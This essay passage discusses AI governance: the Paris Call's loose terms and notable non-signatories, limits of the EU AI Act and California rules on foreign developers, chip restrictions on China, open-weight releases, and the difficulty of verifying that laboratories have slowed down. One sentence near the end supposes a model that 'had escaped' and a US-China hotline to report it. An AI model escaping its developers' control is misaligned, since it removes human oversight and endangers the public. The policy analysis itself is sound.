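An agreement restrains only the companies that join it. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share warnings about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Google and Meta had joined the White House accord six weeks earlier, so they were not refusing every commitment. But the Paris Call gives a careful company no assurance that Google will maintain its safeguards, because Google has not signed it, and little assurance about OpenAI, because the terms are so loose.

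Foreign developers are harder to bind. The EU's AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever it is based, and its safety rules cover the most capable models even if their weights are open. But a fine has little effect on a company with no office or assets in Europe. California's heavier duties apply only above an annual revenue limit, and a foreign laboratory could stay under that limit while publishing a very capable model.

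Amodei proposes negotiating with China while restricting its supply of chips. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei supports three bills on the subject. If the restrictions work, American companies can slow down without losing their lead, and don't have to trust Chinese companies as much. Parekh reports that Huang, whose company sells the chips, has taken the opposite position all year.

Legislators cannot recall published weights, but they can set conditions for future releases. Since open models trail closed ones by months, a rule on the newest systems could take effect before anyone can download an equivalent open model. If open models already have an ability, restricting it only in closed models would mainly protect against people who cannot run the open ones.

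Even companies willing to slow down would need a way to confirm that the others had done so. Evaluators with full and lasting access could inspect training schedules, computing budgets and internal messages at the American laboratories. Nobody has arranged anything similar in China. Amodei welcomed the White House's steps towards a hotline on which the American and Chinese governments would report AI incidents to each other. Either government could use the hotline to warn the other that a model had escaped, but not to verify that a laboratory in the other country had stopped training.
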